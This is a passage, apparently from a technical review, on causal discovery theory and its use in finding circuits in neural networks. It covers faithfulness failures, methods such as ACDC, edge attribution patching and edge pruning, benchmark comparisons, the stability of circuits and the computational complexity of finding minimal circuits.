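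This kind of identification can fail if its assumption is false. Suppose someone first draws the total Y with the probabilities of two dice, then picks X at random from the rolls that could have produced that total. The data would have the same distribution as before, but now Y causes X, so a method that assumes additive noise would return the wrong arrow.

### How many experiments suffice

Experiments can settle the direction without such assumptions. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) asked how many experiments a researcher needs to identify any DAG on N variables. In each experiment, the researcher randomises some of the variables, setting them to values that depend on nothing else, which removes the arrows pointing into them.

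Suppose we randomise X but not Y. If X and Y remain dependent whatever else we hold fixed, there must be an arrow from X to Y. Otherwise, there is either an arrow from Y to X or no arrow. We can find out which with another experiment that randomises only Y or neither variable. An experiment that randomises both gives no information about the link between them.

If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify any graph with more than two variables, and the worst case requires all of them. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂N + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough. For example, eight variables can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one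 digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. A fourth run without any intervention shows which variables are adjacent. Randomising one variable at a time may take seven experiments instead of these four.

| Variables | One at a time | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 158 (the nodes of GPT-2 small) | 157 | 8 |

If one can randomise only a limited number of variables together, the number of experiments falls in between. With 64 variables and at most eight randomised at a time, the paper's formula gives 19 experiments.

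The theorem holds only if there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which samples the researcher sees. It still requires the faithfulness condition, so the independences in each experiment must match the graph perfectly. The theorem doesn't account for how many samples each experiment needs. Eberhardt and colleagues describe their results as the lowest of worst-case bounds.

Typical graphs need fewer experiments. In a computational study of random graphs, Squires and Uhler report that fewer than four well-chosen interventions on single variables were usually enough. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies interventions chosen at random. It replaces the faithfulness condition with a weaker one that allows hidden common causes. Under this condition, intervening on X noticeably shifts Y if and only if a path of arrows leads from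 X to Y. As the number of variables grows, the expected share of arrows that the method points the wrong way shrinks towards zero in dense random graphs, but for sparse ones the paper proves only that this share stays below a constant. The weaker condition can still fail if the effects along two paths from X to Y cancel.

### What single-neuron interventions recover

Experiments like these would take little effort to run on a neural network, but we would learn almost nothing from them. Bleher (2026) observes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that intervening on one neuron reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream of it. Intervening on each neuron in turn therefore reproduces the architecture, which the researcher already knew. The theorems also take the variables as given, but the variables of a useful explanation may be spread over many neurons.

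Intervening on groups of neurons could reveal more, since a group can have an effect that none of its members has alone. But there are far more groups than neurons. To test whether one group affects another, we assign each neuron to the first group, the second or neither. This gives at most 3^6 = 729 combinations for the six hidden neurons of the XOR network, and about 5 × 10^47 for a hundred neurons.

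Bleher's method builds groups of neurons step by step and keeps a group only if the smaller groups inside it have already passed. In two tiny networks trained to classify points by quadrant, it found structures of up to 365 simplices (ordered sets of causally linked neurons), compared with at most 23 in versions that Bleher designed by hand. However, untrained networks with random weights produced structures of similar size. Their links are causal too, so finding many causal links between neurons is weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

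An exact intervention can still be unrealistic. Setting some neurons to zero can put a network in a state that no input would produce, and Bleher warns that this may disrupt several features at once. The method avoids this by changing the input until the chosen neurons are inactive, so it only examines states that an input can produce.

### Why independence tests fail on activations

The wiring doesn't help in finding a smaller graph. An alternative is to apply causal discovery methods to activations recorded on many inputs, but this has a basic problem, which a network with three layers of one neuron each can illustrate. The input X takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, the hidden neuron computes Y = ReLU(X − 1), and the output is Z = 2Y + 1.

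| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |

The true graph is X → Y → Z, and each pair of variables is dependent. But if we hold X fixed, Y and Z are constants, and a constant is independent of everything. If we hold Y fixed, Z is a constant, so X and Z are independent. If we hold Z fixed, Y is a constant, so X and Y are independent. Verma and Pearl's procedure for recovering a graph links two variables only if no set of other variables makes them independent. Here every pair has such a set, so the procedure would return a graph with no arrows. That graph can't explain why the variables are dependent, so no DAG is faithful to these data.

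The failure can occur even when only part of the system is deterministic. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers the same chain with only Y computed exactly from its parent. The PC algorithm, a standard method based on independence tests, then keeps the link between X and Y but deletes the true one between Y and Z. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about abstraction. If Y is the average of several variables and Z depends on that average, no graph containing all of them is faithful. This is a problem for interpretability because its high-level variables are supposed to be functions of the activations.

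*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR-type connections, along with cancellation and determinism, as ways faithfulness can fail. If A and B are independent fair coin flips, their XOR has a 50% chance of being 1 whether A is 0 or 1, so it is independent of A. It is also independent of B, although A and B together determine it.

Interventions solve this problem in the three-layer network. If we set Y to 2 while X is 0, Z becomes 5. If we then change X while holding Y at 2, Z stays at 5. These two experiments show that Z depends on Y, and that X affects Z only through Y. Without an intervention, X = 0 and Y = 2 never occur together, however much data we record.

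*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several attempts by statisticians to repair the observational methods. One method from the 1990s removes all deterministic variables before looking for a graph, which in a neural network would remove everything except the input. Others use extra tests to detect deterministic relations, but they too can identify a graph only up to an equivalence class.

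Garrabrant and colleagues propose factored space models, which describe the possible states of a system as combinations of independent factors instead of using a graph. Each variable is a function of those factors, and its history is the smallest set of factors that it depends on (the definition needs more care when we hold something fixed). Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. In the XOR example, the factors are the two coin flips. The history of A contains only the first flip, while that of the output contains both, so A and the output are structurally dependent. They are independent in the data only because B is fair, and they become dependent if B comes up 1 more often than 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors.

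This handles deterministic variables without special treatment, but so far it covers only finite sets of values, and the paper mentions neural networks only as an application of interest. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on identifying circuits, lists two other alternatives. "Causal spaces" don't require the researcher to choose the variables first, and "counterfactual spaces" describe comparisons between two runs, like the one an interchange intervention makes.

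### When removing a cause changes nothing

Interventions can also miss causes. If a network computes A OR B and both are 1, setting either one alone to 0 doesn't change the output, as with the two redundant copies of an input bit. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an effect has several causes, each of which would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability methods systematically miss such causes because they look for components whose absence would have changed the output.

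The direction of the patch makes a difference. Take a clean run in which A and B are both 1 and a corrupted run in which both are 0. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* calls the two directions denoising and noising. They give opposite answers for OR and AND:

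| Gate | One clean input in the corrupted run | One corrupted input in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | Output restored | No change |
| A AND B | No change | Output lost |

So a study that patches in only one direction will miss both causes at one kind of gate. Patching in both directions would find them in this small example, but it would find none of the four causes at a gate such as (A OR B) AND (C OR D). If all four inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, no single patch in either direction changes the output.

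Testing more varied inputs often helps. When A is 1 and B is 0, removing A changes the output of A OR B. But if A and B are copies of the same earlier value, they agree on every input, and we can detect their role only by patching both together or by patching one of them from 0 to 1.

### Links that don't add up to a chain

A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and without ducking the hiker would have died. But the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

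Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A must be able to produce every value of B, and every path from A to C must pass through B. The boulder example meets the first condition because the boulder's presence or absence determines whether the hiker ducks. It fails the second because the boulder can also kill the hiker directly. Mueller expects most neurons to fail both conditions, since each receives input from many others and has many routes to the output.

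A circuit-finding method that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output may leave out the ones that explain how an important intermediate value arises. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had mapped how the model continues numbered lists, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a model trained to represent activations using a few features from a large learned set). The study's circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no arrows into that feature. When Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation in place of the model's output, the graph showed features for specific numbers feeding into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

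Including every local link in this way also brought features for numbered citations into the new graph. These features probably reflected the texts in the dataset more than the way the model counts. Mueller suggests using more diverse data to find the links, then testing the explanation on separate data that differ in controlled ways.

### Self-repair

In the OR example, both causes are active all along. A network may also have a backup that becomes active only when another part fails, like the later layers in the Hydra effect paper. That 2023 experiment shows that self-repair happens in a trained language model, but not how strong the effect is in the much larger models of 2026.

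Self-repair can make the measured effect of removing a component smaller than the component's contribution. Suppose component A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a backup adds 1, for a score of 4. When a researcher removes A, the backup adds 3 instead, so the score falls only to 3. The total effect of removing A is a loss of 1 point, though A was contributing 3. If the researcher holds the backup at its normal value while removing A, the score falls to 1, and this loss of 3 points is A's direct effect.

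In the graph, A affects the score through two paths that partly cancel. It raises the score by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 by suppressing the backup. If the backup made up for the whole loss, the paths would cancel exactly and removing A would change nothing, as in the linear models that violate the faithfulness condition. The standard argument that exact cancellation has probability zero is less reassuring here because it treats the strengths of the arrows as random draws, whereas training sets a network's weights together. A backup that restores most of the score is a near-cancellation produced by training.

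## How do search methods avoid testing every graph?

GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 candidate circuits, and no search method tests more than a tiny fraction of them. Each method relies on an assumption about the untested ones, for example that an edge that looks useless at one step of the search won't matter at a later step. Backup components and self-repair can make such an assumption false.

Most circuit-finding methods are related to an older method in causal discovery or numerical analysis. The conditions that must hold for the shortcut to work are often easier to see in the older method.

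### Stepwise search

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent. Next it holds one other variable fixed and deletes the links between pairs that become independent, then it holds two fixed, and so on. The variables it holds fixed must still be linked to one of the pair, so each deletion leaves fewer tests for later.

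For example, rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn. If rain and the sprinkler are independent, PC deletes the link between them. It keeps the link between each of them and the lawn, because those pairs remain dependent in every test. PC then works out directions by looking for colliders, which are common effects of two variables. Rain and the sprinkler are independent without holding the lawn fixed, so the lawn must be their common effect, and both arrows point to it.

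If ten variables each have at most two neighbours in the true graph, PC needs at most 1,665 different tests instead of 11,520, because it never has to hold more than two variables fixed. But PC permanently deletes a link after a single finding of independence, which is only safe if the faithfulness condition holds and there is enough data for the tests to give correct results.

Greedy equivalence search uses a score that rises with a graph's fit to the data and falls with its complexity. It moves between Markov equivalence classes instead of single DAGs. It starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the single addition that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it repeatedly makes the removal that raises the score most, until no removal helps either. Greedy searches often stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better graph exists, but David Chickering proved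 in 2002 that greedy equivalence search reaches the right class if it has unlimited data and the faithfulness condition holds.

Both methods fail on XOR. When the inputs are two fair coin flips, every pair among the inputs and output is independent, so PC deletes all three links in the first round and greedy equivalence search never adds an arrow.

ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, resembles the removal half of greedy equivalence search. It works backwards from the output:

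1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
2. Start at the output node. For each edge into it, replace the activation that the edge carries with the stored one, and run the clean prompts.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the full model. If removing the edge increases this distance by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
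4. Repeat with the next node back, until every node has had its turn.

The usual distance is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero only if they are identical.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

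ACDC needs one run per edge, or 32,491 for GPT-2 small. That is far fewer than testing all 2^32,491 possible subgraphs, but it still takes a lot of compute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used about 736 GPU-hours to extract circuits from five models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

No theorem like Chickering's guarantees that ACDC finds the right circuit. ACDC assumes that it can safely remove an edge that has little effect on the current subgraph, whichever other edges it removes later. At an OR gate with both inputs on, it therefore removes whichever input it tests first and keeps the other.

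### Continuous relaxation

Stepwise methods have to try changes one by one because an arrow is either there or not. If each arrow has a strength that can take any value, a computer can calculate how to adjust all the strengths at once. It makes a small adjustment in the direction that improves the result fastest, then recalculates. This method, called gradient descent, is also used to train neural networks.

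For causal graphs the difficulty is ruling out cycles. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the rule "no cycles" with a smooth equation. Their method, NOTEARS, puts the strengths of all possible arrows between d variables into a table W, where row i and column j hold the strength of the arrow from i to j. It then requires

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

W∘W is the table with every entry squared, so negative strengths can't cancel positive ones. In the k-th power of this table, the diagonal entries add up all the routes of k arrows from a node back to itself. The exponential combines the powers for every k, giving long routes less weight, and "tr" adds up the diagonal. Subtracting d removes the routes of length zero, so the result, h, is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. If A → B has strength 0.5 and B → A has strength 0.1, h is about 0.0025, and setting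 either strength to zero makes h zero.

NOTEARS searches for the connection strengths that best predict each variable from its parents, with a penalty that favours sparse graphs. Calculating h, which is zero only when the graph has no cycles, takes on the order of d³ operations for d variables. For ten variables, that is about a thousand operations, while the number of possible DAGs is 4.2 × 10^18. The search repeats this calculation many times, and it may end at a graph that isn't the best one but that small changes can't improve.

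*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the scale of the variables in simulated data could explain much of the early success of continuous methods like this one. In the usual simulations, each variable is the sum of its parents' effects and its own noise, so variance tends to grow in the direction of the arrows. A simple method that uses this pattern did as well as the continuous ones.

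The squared error that NOTEARS minimises makes it sensitive to scale. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y is X plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The table gives the total squared error for each direction, leaving out the penalty for sparsity:

| Units | X → Y | Y → X | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | X → Y |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Neither |
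| X in units a thousand times smaller | 1,000,000 + 1 | 2 + 500,000 | Y → X |

The first number in each sum is the variance of the parent, which no other variable predicts, and the second is the error in predicting the child. Changing the unit of X from metres to millimetres reverses the arrow the method chooses. Reisach and colleagues found that the same algorithms failed to recover even the equivalence class on rescaled data. The method's apparent ability to find directions therefore depends on an assumption about noise, such as equal variances, that real measurements may not satisfy.

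A neural network's wiring has no cycles, so the network version doesn't need the formula. Edge pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The next component then receives

z · (clean activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation).

An edge is in the circuit if its mask z is 1 and out if z is 0. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's and to remove as many edges as possible. Random noise in the masks helps push them to exactly 0 or 1, and the method rounds the rest using a cut-off such as 0.5. Using edge masks alone made very sparse circuits hard to reach, so the method adds a second set of masks that can switch off whole nodes.

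All masks change together, so the method can account for cases where removing two edges does more damage than removing either one. On a version of the John-and-Mary task with 30 sentence templates, edge pruning found circuits as faithful as those of the next-best method, with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits with 0.04% of the edges, about 1,550, that evaluated logical expressions as well as the full model did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that mask methods usually find sparser circuits than ACDC or attribution methods.

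Learning the masks requires a training run, with a forward and a backward pass at each step. The number of passes doesn't have to grow with the number of edges, but memory use does, because each component now has its own mix of inputs. The method assumes, without a guarantee, that gradient descent will end near a good circuit and that rounding the masks won't spoil it. A mask of 0.5 blends two activations into one that neither prompt would produce, so a set of masks could work well before rounding and badly afterwards.

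### Local approximation

A third shortcut takes much less computation. It estimates the change in a function's output by multiplying the change in its input by the function's slope. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation, and it is accurate if the function is close to a straight line between the old and new inputs.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of corrupting an edge as

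(corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the metric at the clean activation).

The metric is a number that measures the behaviour, and its gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients in training, supplies the gradients for all edges at once. EAP therefore needs three passes per pair of prompts, while ACDC needs a run for each of 32,491 edges. EAP then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k.

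EAP's estimates are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that they were only weakly related to the real effects of patching (R² = 0.27). On average, EAP overestimated the effects about twofold. Yet on two of three tasks, it recovered the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did. A rough ranking can be good enough when most edges hardly matter. Running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept improved the results further.

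But EAP can also miss an edge completely. Suppose the metric is ReLU(e − 1), where e is an activation that changes from 0 on the clean prompt to 2 on the corrupted one. The metric rises from 0 to 1, but its slope at e = 0 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. If the two prompts are swapped, the slope at e = 2 is 1, so EAP estimates a change of −2, twice the true change of −1.

EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean run. In the first example, the slope is 0 for half of the way and 1 for the other half, so the average over the whole path is 0.5 and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exact. With five evenly spaced points, a common choice, the estimate is 0.8. The usual variant, EAP-IG-inputs, interpolates between the two prompts' input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words). Another variant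 interpolates between activations inside the model, which multiplies the amount of computation by the number of layers.

Even with better slopes, these methods still assume that the effects of removing single edges add up to the effect of removing many. But one missing edge can ruin a circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made John-and-Mary circuit had a fidelity of 0%. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuit overlapped heavily with the one from real patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP.

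### Which method works best?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It tests circuits of ten sizes from each method, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the choice of circuit size doesn't decide the winner. The score is the area between perfect fidelity and the curve of fidelity against circuit size, so 0 is best.

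| Method | GPT-2, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

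Dashes mark methods that needed too much time or memory. The learned masks come from uniform gradient sampling. The comparison does not include edge pruning or ACDC. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average.

Patching each edge separately measures the exact effect that EAP estimates, yet it did far worse than EAP on Qwen-2.5. In a model with a known circuit, it even identified the circuit's edges less well than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that the exact effects of single edges may still poorly predict the effect of removing several edges together. However, their learned masks, which are optimized over many edges at once, didn't rank first either.

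*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies did particularly well in a competition on this benchmark: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

Tests from 2026 gave conflicting results for EAP-IG. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four methods 30 times each on fourteen tasks, with all circuits for a task kept to the same size. It measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. On the John-and-Mary task, EAP-IG circuits averaged 98%, ACDC's 95%, EAP's 90% and those from learned masks 86%. On ten tasks in small models built around known circuits, EAP-IG averaged at least 99.7% every time. Learned masks fell to 33% on a task about acronyms, where the other methods reached 83–86%. But each run had at most 300 training steps and 30 minutes,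 so this may be weak evidence about mask methods in general.

Bayat Makou and colleagues got the opposite result. Each of their prompts is a list of unrelated words that ends by repeating the first five, and the model has to supply the word that followed them the first time. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. They point out that keeping the k highest-ranked edges can produce disconnected pieces that carry no signal to the output. If that is the reason, the problem lies less in EAP-IG's scores than in how one assembles a circuit from them. Comparisons should report the assembly method as well as the scoring method.

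### How much the circuits vary

Circuit studies usually report the result of one search on one dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) asked how much that result could vary. They used EAP-IG on three tasks with GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

In the main experiment, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They searched for a circuit using each dataset and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits, defined as the number of edges the two share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits with 100 edges each share about 72.

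| Model and task | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama, later year | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama, John and Mary | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama (instructions), later year | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama (instructions), John and Mary | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama (instructions), verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 |

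The perfect overlap in the second row is weak evidence of stability, because the GPT-2 circuits for that task had a single edge. Without this row, the average would be 0.50. The Llama circuits for two of the tasks gave a different answer from the full model on most inputs. They are too inaccurate to serve as explanations, so their instability is little evidence about circuits that work. The best evidence comes from the task with the years, where Llama's circuits had an error of about 0.2 but overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42.

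Overlap was higher, about 0.8, with freshly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. The error also differed a lot between these conditions (0.15 against 0.66 for Llama on the John-and-Mary task), so the conditions probably differ in more than the choice of prompts.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues also patched every edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its average. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Because a cut-off determines which edges are kept, a small difference in an edge's average can add it to the circuit or remove it. Méloux and colleagues caution that this instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally right, since more data or better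 estimates might reduce it.

*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit from the company Lexsi Labs, describes circuits from EAP and EAP-IG as highly stable when the data change. Some of the disagreement with the variance study may arise because the toolkit scores whole nodes or neurons, whereas the study compared edges. Two circuits can use the same attention heads but connect them differently.

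The circuits ACDC finds also depend on the words used. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with new words of similar frequency, the average overlap between the circuits ranged from 0.80 in their smallest model to 0.39 in the largest.

The variance study then kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings. On the years task in the instruction-following Llama, one version of EAP-IG patched in average activations, added up each edge's scores across prompts, and found a circuit with 28 edges. A second version patched in activations from corrupted prompts, took each edge's median score, and found a circuit with 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges but had similar errors, 0.19 and 0.20.

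Still, the searches are far from random. The study ran the same task in GPT-2 small with many combinations of settings and data, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the searches all excluded the same 99% or so of the edges. But only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### What the settings decide

ACDC's threshold limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. If removing each of 100 edges adds 0.009 and the effects add up, ACDC removes them all at a threshold of 0.01, for a total increase of 0.9, and keeps them all at 0.008. In their largest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0006, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.5, about 800 times the threshold. Moving to the next threshold they had tried, about 2.5 times higher or lower, changed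 the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three. The number k has the same role in methods that rank edges.

The order of removal matters whenever edges can replace each other. Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers before those from earlier ones, and attention heads with higher numbers before those with lower ones. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so if two of them do the same job, which one ends up in the circuit can depend on their numbers. Conmy and colleagues noticed that the order had an effect in one of their experiments. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a model that finds formulas to fit data, and compared a similar one-by-one removal method with its own search method. Early removals often locked the one-by-one method into larger circuits, two of which gave wrong results on new examples.

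The type of patching determines what "removing" an edge means. One can replace its activation with zero, with an average, or with the value from another prompt. Many researchers prefer the last option, since zeros and averages can be unrealistic. But no option is best everywhere. On two tiny models compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with activations from other inputs, and with zeros it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold. The benchmark table shows a large effect in the other direction, with EAP's score on GPT-2 going from 0.03 to 0.29 when it used averages. (The benchmark tests circuits by patching in activations from other prompts, which favours methods that search in the same way.)

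When patching uses activations from another prompt, the result also depends on which prompt is chosen. If the corrupted sentence differs from the clean one only in a name, edges that carry information about the rest of the sentence have nearly the same activations in both runs and will look unimportant, even if the model's output depends on them. The circuit then explains only how the model processes the difference between the two prompts.

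The result of a search depends on the metric it uses to measure each change. A common metric for the John-and-Mary task is the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" before it turns scores into probabilities. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small lower this difference. Removing one raises it, so a search that only checks for a drop will discard the head, even though it is part of how the model works. ACDC missed these heads when it used the logit difference, and with the KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. The basic form of EAP can't use the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been changed. Every gradient there is zero, and so is every estimated effect.

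Even a sensible metric can rank the worse of two circuits higher. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size that the same method had found for the same task. On the four tasks in ordinary language models, the circuit with the better KL divergence reproduced the model's answers less often in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method. The two criteria can reasonably rank circuits differently, since a tiny change in probabilities may flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. The loss was usually small, averaging one to two percentage points in the pairs where the rankings differed. When the score came from patching with zeros instead, the share of such pairs rose to 38–44%, and for learned masks the average loss rose to almost 12 points.

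## How hard is it to find the smallest circuit that works?

If two circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, researchers usually prefer the smaller one because it leaves less to interpret. ACDC, edge pruning and the attribution methods look for small circuits, but none is guaranteed to find the smallest. Results from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem takes, suggest that no fast method could find the smallest circuit in every network.

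An algorithm is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP. A problem is inapproximable if guaranteeing an answer close to the best one is just as hard as finding the best one.

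### Hardness in causal discovery

David Chickering proved in 1996 that learning a causal graph from data by finding the highest-scoring DAG is NP-hard if the limit on parents per variable is two or more. The proof covers discrete variables and a standard Bayesian score. If the limit is one, fast algorithms exist.

In 2004, Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek showed that the problem stays hard even with unlimited data. This doesn't contradict Chickering's theorem about greedy equivalence search, because the hard cases violate the faithfulness condition.

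Even an identifiable causal structure can also be hard to find. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied methods that look for causes by comparing data from different settings. For example, a program that tells cows from camels could use the animal's shape or the background, since cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. If 95% of the animals stand on their usual background in one set of photographs and 70% in another, the best prediction from the background differs between the sets, while the best prediction from shape stays the same. So the methods search for a set of variables that gives the same best prediction in every setting.

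Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, even with only two settings, linear predictions and exact knowledge of all the correlations. The problem remains NP-hard when the data determine the right set uniquely, so more data or better identifiability wouldn't remove the difficulty.

### Which questions about circuits are hard?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked the same kind of question about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate part. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are removed. The definition can cover either some given inputs or every possible input.

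| What to find | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that produce another input's output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
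| At most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Fast | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Fast | Open |

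An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed answer to it is quick to check. The other labels for hard problems stand for classes at least as difficult.

The proof for sufficient circuits converts the problem of whether some four guests at a party all know one another into a network. This problem is NP-hard if the size of the group can vary. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each guest, one for each pair of guests who know each other, and one output neuron. The input switches on all the guest neurons. A pair neuron is on only if the neurons for both guests are on, and the output is 1 only if at least six pair neurons are on, because four people form six pairs.

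Now we ask for a circuit of at most 12 neurons that still outputs 1. Besides the input and output neurons, it can contain at most ten others. At least six of these must be pair neurons, and six pairs involve at least four guests, so the circuit must contain exactly four guests and all six pairs among them. Finding this circuit therefore also identifies the group.

This network has only four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, which helps to explain why restricting such features doesn't make the problem easy. Looking only for small circuits doesn't make it easy either. Trying every set of k neurons out of n takes roughly n^k runs, which soon becomes unmanageable as k grows. Adolfi and colleagues show that, given a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP, no algorithm for finding sufficient circuits can confine the explosive growth in running time to a factor that depends only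 on k, as one taking 2^k · n steps would. Capping the total number of neurons does help, but only because one can then try every circuit.

Approximating the smallest set is also hard for the first five rows of the table. No fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none can meet every percentage margin a researcher might choose. This also holds for algorithms that use randomness or may fail in a few cases. For sufficient circuits, however, the proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm with a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times as large as the smallest.

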